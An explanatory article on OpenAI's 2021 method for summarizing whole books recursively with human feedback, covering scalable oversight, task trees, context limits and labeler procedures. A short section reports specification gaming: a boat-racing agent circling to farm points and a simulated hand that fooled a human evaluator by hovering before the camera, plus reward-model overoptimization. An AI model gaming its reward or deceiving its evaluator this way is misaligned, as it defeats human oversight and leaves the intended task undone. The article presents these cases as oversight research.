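# Recursive summarization of entire books with human feedback

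## Why a book summary is hard to supervise

Recursive summarization with human feedback is a method for training a language model to summarize texts much longer than it can take in at once. The model summarizes short passages of a book, then summarizes those summaries, and continues until a single summary covers the whole book. OpenAI made the method public in September 2021. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) describes it in full, and OpenAI's short post *Summarizing books with human feedback* (September 23, 2021) explains why the company did the work.

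OpenAI's alignment team, which works on getting AI systems to act as people intend, chose book summarization mainly to find out whether people can train a model on a task too long for them to check directly. The team used mostly fiction because it believed fiction was the hardest kind of book to summarize. Jeff Wu and Long Ouyang contributed equally, Daniel Ziegler, Nisan Stiennon and Ryan Lowe worked on the project full-time for most of its duration, and Jan Leike and Paul Christiano managed the team.

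A simple program cuts a book into short passages. Labelers (paid, trained workers) write summaries of some of these passages, and a version of GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model from 2020, learns to imitate them. Labelers then compare pairs of the model's summaries of the same passage and pick the better one, and further training pushes the model toward the kind of summary they pick. Next, the program joins consecutive summaries into a new text, which the model summarizes and labelers judge in the same way. After a few rounds, the model produces a summary of the entire book, and the labelers who trained it have not had to read the book. The summaries were plausible but, on average, clearly worse than human ones.

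### The cost of one honest judgment

The direct way to supervise book summaries is to have people read whole books and write or judge whole summaries. Wu and colleagues found that a labeler took over 12 hours on average to read a book and over an hour more to write the summary, more than 50 times as long as one of the small tasks into which they divided the work. Their project used enough labeler time for about 100,000 small judgments and written summaries. The same hours would have produced summaries of at most 2,000 whole books.

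The factor of 50 applies to the naive way of collecting the data. There are ways to reduce the labeling time, though none looked very good in 2021. One can scrape existing summaries from study guides such as SparkNotes, but these cover only a few hundred well-known books; one such collection held 439 book-summary pairs. One can also ask each reader for several summaries of the same book, so that 12 hours of reading produces more than one. Wu and colleagues found it difficult to get labelers to write several summaries that really differed, but they thought the idea could save a lot of time if done well.

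Human judgments were much quicker to collect in the experiments that established learning from them in modern AI. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people two one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or a video game and asked which was better. People took three to five seconds to answer on average. A whole experiment needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time, less than it takes to read half a novel.

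Researchers use the term *scalable oversight* for the general problem of giving accurate feedback on AI work that is too long or too difficult for people to check directly. Wu and colleagues take the term from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which illustrates the problem with a robot that cleans offices. The owner wants a robot whose work would satisfy someone who spent a few hours inspecting it. Nobody can spend that long on every training example, so the robot has to learn from quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor.

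Book summaries are hard to supervise because books are long, but any educated reader could judge one given two free days. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) poses a harder version of the problem, in which tasks are too complex for people to understand and verify at all. Book summarization is a useful test because researchers can train the model with cheap feedback, then pay a few people to read the books and find out how well that feedback worked. Success with books would not settle what happens when people could not judge the work even with unlimited time.

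### What cheap substitutes reward

Easier measures, chosen because careful judgment is too expensive, can miss major omissions in a summary. For example, a summary could use many words related to the book's topic and contain only accurate sentences, but still leave out the ending.

Training a model on such a measure makes the problem worse, because training favors whatever raises the number. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known example. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players earn points by hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that the score would reflect how well a boat raced. Their agent instead circled in a lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire and crashed into other boats, but it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players without needing to finish the race.

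Human evaluation does not remove the problem if the evaluators cannot see what matters. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) collects around 60 examples of systems that satisfied the literal objective without achieving what was intended. In one, a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object ended up hovering between the object and the camera, which looked like a grasp to the human evaluator. A labeler who rates a summary without having read the book is in much the same position, because a fluent paragraph about events that never happen in the book would look fine.

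### Learning from demonstrations and comparisons

The 2021 method relies on training techniques that OpenAI had already used for short texts. These techniques start from a *pretrained language model*, which has learned to predict the next piece of text from a very large collection of writing. The pieces are called *tokens*, and each is about three quarters of an English word. A model can only take in and write a limited number of tokens at one time, called its *context window*. For the models in this work, the limit was 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words. The books in the training set averaged over 100,000 words, enough to fill the window more than sixty times. The model therefore could not read a whole book at once, and a labeler would need hours to read one.

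Pretraining teaches a model to continue text, and in 2021 OpenAI judged that large pretrained models were not very good at summarizing it. The simplest remedy is to train the model to imitate *demonstrations*, which are summaries written by human labelers. This is called *behavioral cloning*. It works, but it treats all departures from the human text alike, even though an invented fact matters more than a different choice of synonym. The model also learns to imitate the weaker demonstrations along with the good ones.

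In a *comparison*, the labeler reads two summaries of the same text and says which is better. This is easier than writing a summary, because people can often recognize good work that they could not easily produce. People can't judge every one of the many thousands of summaries the model writes during training, so researchers use the comparisons to train a second model, the *reward model*. It gives any summary a score meant to predict the labelers' choice. *Reinforcement learning* then adjusts the summarizing model so that its outputs score higher.

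The reward model is itself a cheap substitute for human judgment, though a much better one than counting words. This compromise persists. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects human oversight to remain expensive, describes using cheaper AI judges for routine judging, and concedes that they will be less accurate than the oversight they replace.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) had already done all of this for short summaries in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, and most of them went on to work on the book project. They took Reddit posts with the posters' own summaries, kept only those with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, and collected about 65,000 comparisons. Labelers preferred the summaries of a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the posters' own 61 percent of the time. They preferred those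 of a model ten times larger, trained only by imitation, 43 percent of the time. Wu and colleagues later pointed out that Reddit users often summarize their posts badly, so beating them is less impressive than it sounds.

Two other findings from 2020 matter for books. ROUGE, a standard automatic measure that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one, agreed with labelers about 57 percent of the time on summaries from the imitation-trained models. On summaries from the feedback-trained model, agreement fell to about 50 percent, which is no better than chance, so ROUGE stopped being useful once the summaries got good. Stiennon and colleagues also found that as they trained harder against an early version of the reward model, the summaries first improved and then got worse, until higher scores went with summaries that labelers liked less. The standard precaution,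 which the book project kept, is a penalty that keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting point.

All of this depended on labelers being able to read a Reddit post in about a minute. Stiennon and colleagues wrote that they were particularly interested in moving on to tasks where people cannot easily evaluate the output, and suggested training AI systems to help.

### Two proposals for helping the judge

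Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) made that suggestion in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, and called it *iterated amplification*. Suppose a city has to choose between two designs for a transit system. No expert can judge the designs at a glance, and seeing how they turn out would take a decade. But an expert can break the question into smaller ones, such as what each design would cost, whom it would serve and what might go wrong. Several copies of the current AI model answer these questions, and the expert combines the answers into a verdict. The model then learns to give that verdict without the intermediate steps.

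At first the model's answers are random, so the expert works mostly alone. Once the model can answer easy questions, the expert can use it to help answer slightly harder ones. The model then learns to answer those, and the process repeats with harder questions. A second model learns to imitate how the expert splits questions and combines answers, so the expert does not have to take part in every example. The splitting can be inefficient, as long as it produces better answers than the model gives on its own.

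Christiano and colleagues tested the idea on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, with a hand-written program in place of the human expert. The model learned almost as quickly as one that had access to the correct answers, which is an encouraging sign that the training is stable. The researchers acknowledged that the experiments didn't test whether people can break up interesting real problems.

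*Recursive reward modeling* also uses help from AI, but for evaluation. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes training a first agent on a task that people can evaluate unaided, then using that agent to help people evaluate a second agent on a harder task, and repeating the process with increasingly hard tasks. In an example very close to the book problem, a user training an AI to write fantasy novels would have to read and assess every novel it produced. An assistant could instead summarize the plot, check the grammar and trace how the characters develop. A model that summarizes books reliably is therefore one of the assistants this method requires.

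The proposal assumes that for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. But judging a book summary takes almost as long as writing one, because the judge still has to read the book. Skipping the writing saves about one hour in thirteen. Comparisons and reward models therefore do little by themselves to make book summaries easier to supervise, and the saving has to come from help with the reading.

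The 2021 method helps labelers by giving them lower-level summaries. To judge a summary of several chapters, a labeler reads the model's summaries of their parts instead of the chapters themselves. Wu and colleagues describe the method as a specific case of iterated amplification because it breaks a large task into small ones. They say it is also a form of recursive reward modeling if the lower-level summaries are seen as aids to the human judge.

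The book method is simpler than either proposal in a few ways. In iterated amplification, the expert decides which smaller questions to ask, and the model learns to make such decisions too. For books, a fixed program cuts the text by length, so the model doesn't learn where to cut or what to ask. Iterated amplification also trains on questions of every size from the beginning, while Wu and colleagues began with the passages at the bottom, the *leaf tasks*, and moved upward only once those summaries looked reasonable, since asking labelers to judge a summary of nonsense would waste their time. Because every task in the book method is summarization, a single model can work at all levels and act as its own assistant, whereas Leike and colleagues had pictured assistants whose tasks differ from the one they help to judge.

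Iterated amplification splits a task only during training, and the finished model answers the large question directly. The book model never reaches that stage and still has to work through the passages and intermediate summaries of every new book, because its context window cannot hold a whole book.

Leike and colleagues left open whether one agent's mistakes lead to larger mistakes in the next. Recursive book summarization has this risk because labelers judge a higher-level summary only against the summaries beneath it, without the book's text to check. If the model misreads a scene at the lowest level, a higher-level summary that faithfully repeats the mistake will get a good rating.

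## Cutting a book into a tree of summarization tasks

In the 2021 project, a fixed program divided each book into tasks small enough for labelers to judge. If a text was short enough, the model summarized it directly. Otherwise, the program cut it into pieces and applied the same rule to each one. Researchers call this kind of splitting *task decomposition*.

According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI unveils model that can summarize books of any length*, OpenAI did not provide the source code and had no plans to release the model. The pseudocode in the paper's appendix is therefore the fullest public description of the procedure.

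### The procedure

The program first uses handwritten rules to strip out front and back matter, such as publishing details. The rules miss some of it, so Wu and colleagues told labelers to leave the summary empty for any such passage that remained. Removing the back matter did not seem necessary in the end, even though the model had seen hardly any in training.

The program then cuts the remaining text into parts of similar length. It tries to cut at chapter boundaries or at runs of blank lines, but this isn't guaranteed, so a cut can land in the middle of a scene. A random number shifts the exact positions. When Wu and colleagues evaluated the finished models, they moved the cuts to get different summaries of a book from the same model, even with the model set to always choose its most likely next token. The summaries varied significantly. This variation is useful for evaluation, but it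 is also a weakness of the method, because the position of the cuts has little to do with what matters in the story.

Simplified from the paper's appendix, the procedure looks like this:

```
summarize(text, depth, earlier):
    if text is short enough for one task:
        input = text
    else:
        input = empty
        for each part in split(text):
            add summarize(part, depth + 1, earlier) to input

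    context = the latest summaries in earlier[depth] that fit
    summary = model(context, input)
    add summary to earlier[depth]
    return summary
```

The first call passes in the whole book, a depth of 0 and an empty record of earlier summaries. Only the line that begins with "summary" uses the language model. Everything else, including the "split" function, is ordinary code.

The program starts with the whole book and keeps cutting until it reaches a short passage at the beginning, which the model summarizes. The model then summarizes the following passages in order until it has finished a group of them. The program joins the group's summaries, and the model summarizes the result before work starts on the next group.

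### The size of the tree

The tasks form a tree, with the summary of the whole book at the top and the leaf tasks at the bottom. Every task above the leaves is a *composition task*, in which the model summarizes a sequence of lower-level summaries. A task's *height* is its longest distance down to a leaf, so leaf tasks have height 0. A task's *depth* is its distance from the final summary, which has depth 0.

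A leaf passage is typically about 600 tokens, or 450 words. At height 1, the program joins 10 to 13 leaf summaries. Above that, it aims to join up to 8 summaries at a time, though there may be as few as 2 left near the top. The average book needs about 200 leaf tasks, 20 tasks at height 1, about three at height 2, and one at height 3 that produces the final summary. The model therefore writes roughly 220 summaries for each average book. A few very long books need tasks at height 4 or above.

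Summaries higher up the tree have a higher length limit because they cover more of the book. The limit is 128 tokens for a leaf task, 192 at height 1, and 384 at every height above that. Wu and colleagues aimed to make the text 5 to 10 times shorter at each step. The last step often compresses less because it joins only two or three summaries.

Wu and colleagues later listed the size of the leaves among their mistakes. The reward model had worked less well on 600-token passages than on Reddit posts in the earlier project, and they thought shorter passages and summaries might have shown much sooner that the method could work. Because the procedure is recursive, smaller leaves would still have covered the whole book, but with more tasks.

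More recent systems have mostly done the opposite. *BookAsSumQA* (2025) uses the same split-and-merge procedure, now usually called *hierarchical merging*, and gives 2,048 tokens as an example chunk size, which would have filled the entire context window of the 2021 models. *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025), which builds a test of how well models understand novels, compared chunks of about 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 tokens from five books and chose 4,000. Chunks of that size scored 4.42 out of 5 for coherence and mostly did not cut across scenes or dialogue. *NexusSum* (2025) puts eight scenes in each chunk, summarizes the chunks, and then repeatedly shortens the result in pieces made of whole sentences.

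Wu and colleagues needed passages that labelers could read in a few minutes and that a reward model could learn to score. Designers who only prompt an existing model don't have to collect human judgments, so they can choose longer chunks that keep a scene together.

Very large pieces can also cause errors. *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (2025) separates errors into those caused by dependence between chunks, by the length of the input, and by merging the answers. Its analysis favors splitting when errors grow faster than linearly with length and the chunks do not depend too much on one another. Under those conditions, a weaker model that processes the input in chunks can significantly outperform a stronger one that processes it all at once. Novels are a hard case for splitting because events often depend on something many chapters earlier.

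### How much fits in the context window

Each task, including the summary the model writes, has to fit into 2,048 tokens. The input starts with summaries of earlier parts of the book, followed by the text to summarize and the phrase "TL;DR:" (internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read"), after which the model writes its summary. If the input is too long, the program cuts the earliest material from the earlier summaries until there is room for a new summary of maximum length.

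The table shows how many tokens remain for earlier summaries when every input is at its maximum length. The calculation ignores the few tokens that separate summaries.

| Height | Text to summarize | Room for the new summary | Left for earlier summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | One passage of about 600 tokens | 128 | About 1,320 |
| 1 | 13 summaries of 128 tokens, or 1,664 | 192 | 192 |
| 2 | 8 summaries of 192 tokens, or 1,536 | 384 | 128 |
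| 3 | 8 summaries of 384 tokens, or 3,072 | 384 | None; 1,408 tokens too long |

A leaf task has room for ten full-length earlier summaries. A height-1 task that joins 13 full-length summaries has room for only one earlier summary, and barely that once separators are counted. If it joins ten, it could fit three. At height 2, a full input leaves less than half the space needed for one full-length summary from that level.

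The bottom row could not work as written, but such cases must have been rare. The model rarely reached its length limits, and the final task for an average book joins about three summaries rather than eight. Wu and colleagues also started with a limit of 192 tokens at these heights and raised it to 384 partway through the project. Eight summaries of 192 tokens fit comfortably, and typical lengths stayed much closer to 192 even after the change. The final task also needs no space for earlier summaries, because it covers the entire book and is the only task at its depth.

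### What the model knows about earlier chapters

A passage from the middle of a novel is hard to summarize alone because it may mention "her brother" or "the letter" without saying which one. The program therefore also gives the model *previous context*, which is as many earlier summaries from the same depth as will fit, in order. When the model summarizes pages 5 and 6, for example, it also gets the last part of the summaries of pages 1 to 4.

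Using summaries from the same depth makes sense because they will later appear together, either joined as the input to a higher task or in the context of a later one. Wu and colleagues wanted each summary to flow naturally from the previous one, which is much easier when the previous one is in the model's context.

The caption of the paper's main diagram uses "height" here, while the main text and the appendix use "depth". The two are equivalent in a tree where every leaf is equally far from the top. They differ when one piece is short enough to summarize directly and its neighbor needs another cut. The two tasks then have different heights but the same depth, and the program will join their summaries, so depth is the better rule. The pseudocode uses it too. Depth is also easier to track, because a piece's depth is fixed before the program determines how many more cuts the piece needs.

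Early in the project, Wu and colleagues measured how well an imitation-trained model predicted summaries with and without previous context, and found that the context helped. Including earlier text from the book itself did worse, although the original text contains more information than a summary of it. They attributed this to the models not having enough context length to use the extra text. This is plausible, because in the 1,320 tokens left over at a leaf task, original text would reach back about two passages, while summaries reach back at least ten.

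Ten passages are only about 4,500 words, so a leaf task near the end of a long novel gets no direct information about the beginning. Some of the model's errors come from this kind of missing context. Summaries from one level higher would have covered about six times as much earlier text in the same space, but with less detail about recent events.

Original text can help when models have more room for it. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (Ou and Lapata, 2025) added passages from the source document to the merging step, either in place of the intermediate summaries or as evidence for refining them. With models from the Llama 3.1 family, this produced consistently better summaries of legal and narrative texts than ordinary merging. The finding doesn't directly contradict the 2021 result, because Ou and Lapata added the source text for the summaries being merged,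 whereas Wu and colleagues added text from earlier in the book. It suggests that the 2021 result had more to do with small context windows than with any general advantage of summaries over the original text.

### *Romeo and Juliet*, step by step

OpenAI published some of its summary trees on a demonstration page, where readers could trace a summary down to the original text. Dynamically Typed's *OpenAI Summarizing Books* gives that page's figures for *Romeo and Juliet*, and Praxis' *Look Ma, I shrunk Shakespeare!* has the same word counts for the play and the lowest level of summaries. The averages and compression rates below are calculated from those figures.

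| Stage | Number of texts | Total words | Average words per text | Compression from the stage above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The play | 1 | 25,433 | 25,433 | |
| Leaf summaries | 72 | 5,809 | 81 | 4.4 times |
| Height-1 summaries | 7 | 692 | 99 | 8.4 times |
| Final summary | 1 | 116 | 116 | 6.0 times |

The play is about a quarter as long as an average book in the training set, so its tree stops at height 2. The model wrote 80 summaries in all, and the last is about 219 times shorter than the play. The first step compressed the text slightly less than the intended 5 to 10 times, and the other two steps were within that range.

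Praxis quotes from a leaf summary of the balcony scene that follows the dialogue almost line by line. Juliet asks how Romeo got into the garden, and he says love helped him climb the walls. She warns him that her kinsmen will kill him, and he says the night will keep him safe. A height-1 summary has to cover about ten leaf summaries in about 99 words, or fewer than ten words each. The model therefore has to cut nearly all of this conversation at the next step, choosing what to keep without access to the play's ending.

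The example also shows that there was often more space than in the worst case. About ten leaf summaries of 81 words come to roughly 1,100 tokens. Setting aside another 192 tokens for the new summary would still have left about 750, enough for five earlier summaries from height 1.

*Romeo and Juliet* illustrates the procedure well but is weak evidence of the model's ability, because the play was in GPT-3's training data, as were the other public-domain works OpenAI used as samples.

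### A fixed split or a learned one

A model could in principle learn to ask its own smaller questions, as in iterated amplification. Wu and colleagues give pseudocode for this general version, in which the model asks one question at a time so that later questions can depend on earlier answers. For books, the program does all the splitting, so the model only has to learn to summarize.

This simplification helps because labelers and the model have only one kind of task to learn, and no one has to teach the model which questions to ask.

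The program can also handle a book of any length. Each level of the tree shortens the text by a factor of 5 to 10, so a book ten times as long needs only one or two more levels. The model has more tasks to do, but each task stays the same size. In an Alignment Forum discussion, *Summarizing books with human feedback recursive GPT 3*, a member of the project said the main point for alignment is that the amount of human data does not grow with the length of the book, or perhaps grows only logarithmically. Logarithmic growth would add a fixed amount of data each time the book became ten times as long.

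A fixed tree also lets a reader who doubts a claim in the final summary trace it back to the source. The reader can look for it in the summaries one level down, then in the leaf summaries, and finally in a passage of about 450 words. As Dynamically Typed points out, the same records let researchers see which details the model dropped between the source and the final summary. Tracing works best for isolated facts, and less well for a general statement that draws on many chapters.

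The disadvantage is that the program cannot respond to what is in the book. The project member gave the example of a character who appears in the second chapter but not in the summary of the first. A human reader would turn back to check who this was. A better decomposition would let the model send a question to a copy of itself that had been given the first chapter. The project member expected the fixed method to produce worse summaries than training a model end to end. In retrospect, they thought the team should probably have gone straight to more complicated decompositions. Wu and colleagues thought that learning where to split the book might fix some errors, but not all. For example, growing resentment between two characters may show only in details too small for any chapter summary to include, and cutting the book in better places might not preserve them.

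In 2021, it was an open question whether models could learn to split difficult real-world tasks, but there has been good progress since. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, store a long input in a programming environment instead of putting it into the model's context window. The model starts with only basic information, such as the input's length and a short piece of its beginning. It then writes code to look at parts of the text, cut them up, and call itself or another model on the pieces. On a test in which the answer depends on almost every line of a 131,000-token input, GPT-5 scored 44 by itself. It scored 56 when it could write code and call a smaller model on the pieces, but only 36 when it could write code without making such calls. On questions about large collections of computer code, however, another model, Qwen3-Coder, did worse with the calls, scoring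 56 with them and 66 without.

These results show that a model can choose a useful split itself, and Zhang and colleagues improved a small model's performance by a median of 28 percent with only 1,000 training examples. But researchers can check the answers to their tests automatically, which they can't do for a summary of a novel. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies models that learn to open a separate context for a smaller problem, solve it there and return only the answer. A composition task in the 2021 tree also receives summaries of its parts without the text beneath them, but the program determines when to open a new task.

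Some researchers still prefer a fixed split because it is predictable. *The Y-Combinator for LLMs* (2026) describes a system that chooses the number of pieces before it starts. Each piece is shorter than the text it came from, so the process must eventually stop, and a user can calculate the cost in advance. If a model writes its own splitting code, neither is guaranteed unless someone adds a limit. Predictable cost also mattered in 2021, when every new kind of task would have required more paid human work.

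## Collecting human judgments on the parts

An average book produces about 220 small tasks, but labels on them are useful only if people can work quickly and roughly agree on what a good summary is. Agreement was harder to achieve than speed, and OpenAI had already failed to achieve it once.

### The labelers

For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), OpenAI researchers gave the labeling company Scale AI written instructions and about 100 example comparisons, and Scale's workers labeled the rest of the data. When picking the best of four summaries of a Reddit post, the workers and the researchers agreed 46 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance. According to OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, the workers often gave high ratings to summaries that the researchers thought were average, which made the trained models worse.

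For the 2020 project on Reddit posts, OpenAI hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour rather than by the summary. Stiennon and colleagues first did many comparisons themselves to understand the task. They then gave new labelers paid training on a shared set of summaries. For some pairs, the labelers immediately learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept the people who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough. From then on, 10 to 20 percent of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool, so the researchers could spot people whose answers differed from everyone else's. They fired the lowest performers. They also stayed in close contact with the labelers, who could ask questions in a chat room, at office hours or sometimes on a video call.

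This worked much better. On one set of paired summaries, where guessing would give 50 percent, labelers agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time. The researchers agreed with each other only 73 percent of the time, so most of the remaining disagreement probably came from close calls rather than careless work. After the researchers discussed the comparisons, their agreement rose to about 95 percent. Taking the most common answer from three labelers raised agreement with researchers from 72 to 77 percent. Stiennon and colleagues still usually collected one judgment per pair, preferring to cover more pairs.

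Wu and colleagues used a similar process for books, with many of the same people. They thank 42 labelers by name. All were fluent in English and most were native speakers. A second labeler often gave detailed feedback on the first one's work, and the first could reply.

### What counts as a good summary

The labelers used the same guidelines for writing summaries and for comparing them. There were three main criteria:

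- Coverage: everything in the summary should be important, and the summary should not omit anything more important. A trivial detail counts against it, as does a missing event.
- Accuracy: everything in the summary should faithfully reflect the passage.
- Coherence: the summary should make sense to someone who ignores the passage, without being confusing, ambiguous or illogical.

A fourth criterion, abstraction, applied mainly higher up the tree. Where possible, a summary should describe larger arcs and themes instead of listing events. Labelers decided how much weight to give abstraction.

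The criteria can conflict, and labelers have no formula for weighing them. Stiennon and colleagues give a deliberately hard example from the Reddit project. A woman whose mother left when she was 14 is anxious about shopping for a wedding dress with her future mother-in-law, and is also having trouble with her bridal party. One summary covered both problems but described her as unsure whether to try on dresses at all, which she had not quite said. The other mentioned only that she expected to cry and offend her future mother-in-law, which was accurate but left out most of the story. Four labelers preferred the first summary and three preferred the second.

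Wu and colleagues also told labelers to write summaries in the present tense, follow on smoothly from the previous summary, and make clear whom each pronoun refers to. A line break marks a change of scene, and a note such as "[maybe]" marks something the reader is unsure about. These rules matter more here than for an ordinary summary because each summary becomes part of the input to another task. If a leaf summary says "he" without making clear who that is, whoever works on the next level cannot look it up.

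For a leaf task, a labeler read the earlier summaries and the passage on a website OpenAI had built for this work, then either wrote a summary or compared summaries written by the model. Labelers skipped books that did not tell a story.

Labelers who compared summaries also rated each one from 1 to 7 overall, and at times on the separate criteria. These ratings measured absolute quality, which comparisons cannot do because the better of two summaries may still be bad. At times labelers also highlighted the words where a summary was inaccurate, incoherent or missing something important. Wu and colleagues tried training the reward model on these highlights first. This did not help, but they had explored the idea only briefly and remained excited about it.

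### Judging a summary for its length

A longer summary can include more of the story, so people who want to be well informed tend to prefer it. In the Reddit project, labelers preferred longer summaries, and the models learned to write summaries as long as the limit allowed. OpenAI found that labelers preferred the larger feedback-trained model's summaries to the posters' own 70 percent of the time, but a statistical correction for length lowered this to 65 percent, so some of the apparent improvement came from length.

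Wu and colleagues tried to prevent this problem through the instructions, which asked labelers to treat each summary's length as its budget. If summary A was 100 tokens long and summary B was 200, the labeler was to imagine that A's writer had a budget of 100 tokens and B's had 200, then choose the summary that made better use of its budget. Summary A could therefore win even though it contained less, for example if B used its second hundred tokens to describe an uneventful dinner.

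This is an odd request, since readers don't naturally think this way, but it seems to have worked. Wu and colleagues found that length had an insignificant effect on quality in the book project, so they did not need to correct for it afterward.

A person can write a good summary at many lengths, so for demonstrations the researchers gave labelers various target lengths, typically between half the limit and the full limit, with 20 percent leeway either way. This ensured that the model also wrote summaries of different lengths. If the model went over the hard limit, a program cut off the end of its summary before any labeler saw it.

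### Taking the lower summaries as true

Above the leaves, labelers worked from lower-level summaries, which saved a lot of reading. By Dynamically Typed's word counts for *Romeo and Juliet*, a labeler judging a height-1 summary would read about 830 words of summaries on average, instead of about 3,600 words of the play.

Wu and colleagues told labelers to judge each summary only against the model's direct input. Above the leaves, that input consists of lower-level summaries, so a summary counts as accurate if it matches them, even if they misstate the book.

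Suppose a leaf summary says that the heroine's brother has died, when in the book he is only ill. Under the rule, a height-1 summary that says he is ill is inaccurate, even though it matches the book. The rule therefore lets earlier mistakes through, and it also means that labelers should mark a summary down if the model corrects a mistake because it knows the book from pretraining.

The rule still makes sense because the labeler and the model work from the same information. The model's input doesn't show that the brother is alive. If labelers rewarded facts missing from the input, they would be rewarding lucky guesses, and a model that learned to guess would usually guess wrong.

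In principle, Wu and colleagues preferred to define the task at each point in the tree as summarizing the stretch of the book it covers, with the lower-level summaries serving only as an aid. If those summaries were confusing or contradicted each other, the labeler or the model could go back to the original text. The researchers thought this would be especially compelling if the model could also answer questions about the text, so that a labeler who did not recognize a character could ask about them. The project member in *Summarizing books with human feedback recursive GPT 3* similarly wanted the summarizing model to be able to ask such questions.

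Giving labelers access to the book would also change what the final summary's score measures. They would judge how well the summary describes the book, which was the project's ultimate concern. Under the rule actually used, they judged only how well the model had carried out the last step, which often meant combining two or three shorter summaries.

Wu and colleagues gave three reasons for starting with the simpler version: their models had short context windows, the infrastructure would have been more complicated, and the labelers' task would have been somewhat harder. The context window was probably the most serious obstacle. A height-1 task covers 10 to 13 passages of about 600 tokens each, or 6,000 to 7,800 tokens of the book, and the models could process only 2,048. A labeler could have found the passage about the brother's fate in a few minutes, but the reward model would have had to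 predict the labeler's choice without that passage, unless someone also built a way to supply it.

### How long each label took

Wu and colleagues found that, on leaf tasks, a labeler took about 2.5 minutes to read the passage, then 4 minutes to write a summary or 1.5 minutes to compare two summaries.

| Type of label at a leaf | Minutes reading the passage | Minutes writing or comparing | Total minutes per label |
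|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 2.5 | 4 | 6.5 |
| Single comparison | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4 |
| Comparison in a set of three | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.3 estimated, 1.8 measured |

Most of the time spent on a single comparison goes into reading the passage, so labelers typically compared three summaries of the same passage in every possible pair: A with B, B with C, and A with C. This spreads the 2.5 minutes of reading over three comparisons, so each should take about 2.3 minutes. In practice, each took only 1.8 minutes, which makes comparisons more than three times as fast to collect as demonstrations.

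Wu and colleagues suggest why the measured time was shorter than the estimate. Three separate comparisons would involve six summaries, but here the labeler reads only three. Also, someone who prefers A to B and B to C will almost certainly prefer A to C, so the third comparison takes little thought and adds little information. Three independent choices have eight possible outcomes, or 3 bits of information, while three summaries can be ranked in only six ways, or about 2.58 bits.

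Tasks higher in the tree took longer, but the ratio was similar. A demonstration generally took 10 to 15 minutes, as did a set of three comparisons.

The same trick did not work for demonstrations. The researchers briefly asked labelers to write several summaries of one passage at different lengths, but the results were too similar to be worth collecting.

OpenAI later took the idea much further in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), where labelers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, producing 6 to 36 comparisons. The comparisons from each prompt were so closely related that shuffling them all into one dataset made the reward model overfit in a single pass. It learned the particular examples too closely and became worse at judging new ones. Processing all the comparisons from a prompt together fixed this. Extra comparisons on the same text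 take little additional work, but 36 comparisons from one text are much less varied than 36 from different texts.

Labelers can make comparisons three times as fast as they can write summaries, but a comparison contains at most one bit of information, while a written summary may contain thousands. The better use of a labeler's time depends on how much the model improves with each kind of label, which Wu and colleagues tested during training.

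### The same hours spent on whole books

A whole-book summary takes 13 hours, and a fiftieth of that is just under 16 minutes, so the 50-fold difference fits the slower tasks in the upper part of the tree. Leaf tasks are much quicker. From the times above, one whole-book summary takes about as long as 120 leaf demonstrations or more than 430 leaf comparisons.

The estimate that 100,000 small labels took as much time as at most 2,000 whole books uses the same factor of 50. That is about 16 minutes per label, or 26,000 hours in all. This is an upper limit because many of the labels were quicker. If every label had been a 1.8-minute comparison, the total would have been only 3,000 hours, enough for about 230 books.

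A fairer alternative would let people who had read a whole book compare many summaries of it, just as labelers did with passages. This would spread the 12 hours of reading over many comparisons, but each reader would have to make 288 of them about the same book before the reading time per comparison fell to 2.5 minutes, the same as for a single leaf comparison. Those comparisons would also overlap heavily. Wu and colleagues expected whole-book labels to be harder to learn from, too, because the model would have to work out which parts of a very long text had led to which parts of the summary. They believed training on whole books would probably have been infeasible with naive methods, but they did not try it.

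### Extra context and incoherent inputs

At the beginning of a book, labelers typically did all the leaf tasks under the first composition task in one sitting, which was quicker because they already knew the story so far. But they had read the earlier passages in full, while the model had only summaries of them, a problem the researchers called "contamination".

This could affect a demonstration. A labeler may remember from two passages earlier that the doctor is the heroine's uncle, and write "her uncle" in the summary. If the earlier summaries left out the relationship, the demonstration trains the model to state a fact that isn't in its input. Comparisons are probably less vulnerable, because a model without the extra context wrote both summaries, but a labeler who understands the story better may still notice errors that the reward model cannot detect.

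The reward model's data had a related mismatch for part of the project. When labelers compared two summaries, they typically saw the same earlier summaries for both, but the reward model received different earlier summaries for each. Wu and colleagues did not expect any of these differences to affect their results or conclusions, but they listed the contamination among their mistakes because it complicated their infrastructure and meant that people and the model were doing slightly different tasks. They thought they should probably have used the more general setup from the start.

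A more serious problem appeared in the composition tasks, where labelers agreed with each other less when they rated the input summaries as less coherent. This makes sense because the rule about direct input kept them from checking the book. If the brother dies in one summary and attends a wedding in the next, labelers cannot tell which summary is right, or whether a higher-level summary that mentions the wedding is accurate, so two careful people may well choose differently.

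Labelers could send feedback on input summaries that people had written. Summaries written by the model may be incoherent, which is another reason to start with the leaves. The inputs get worse toward the top of the tree, so the labels there are less reliable. Wu and colleagues give this as one possible reason why training on the full tree did not improve the results.

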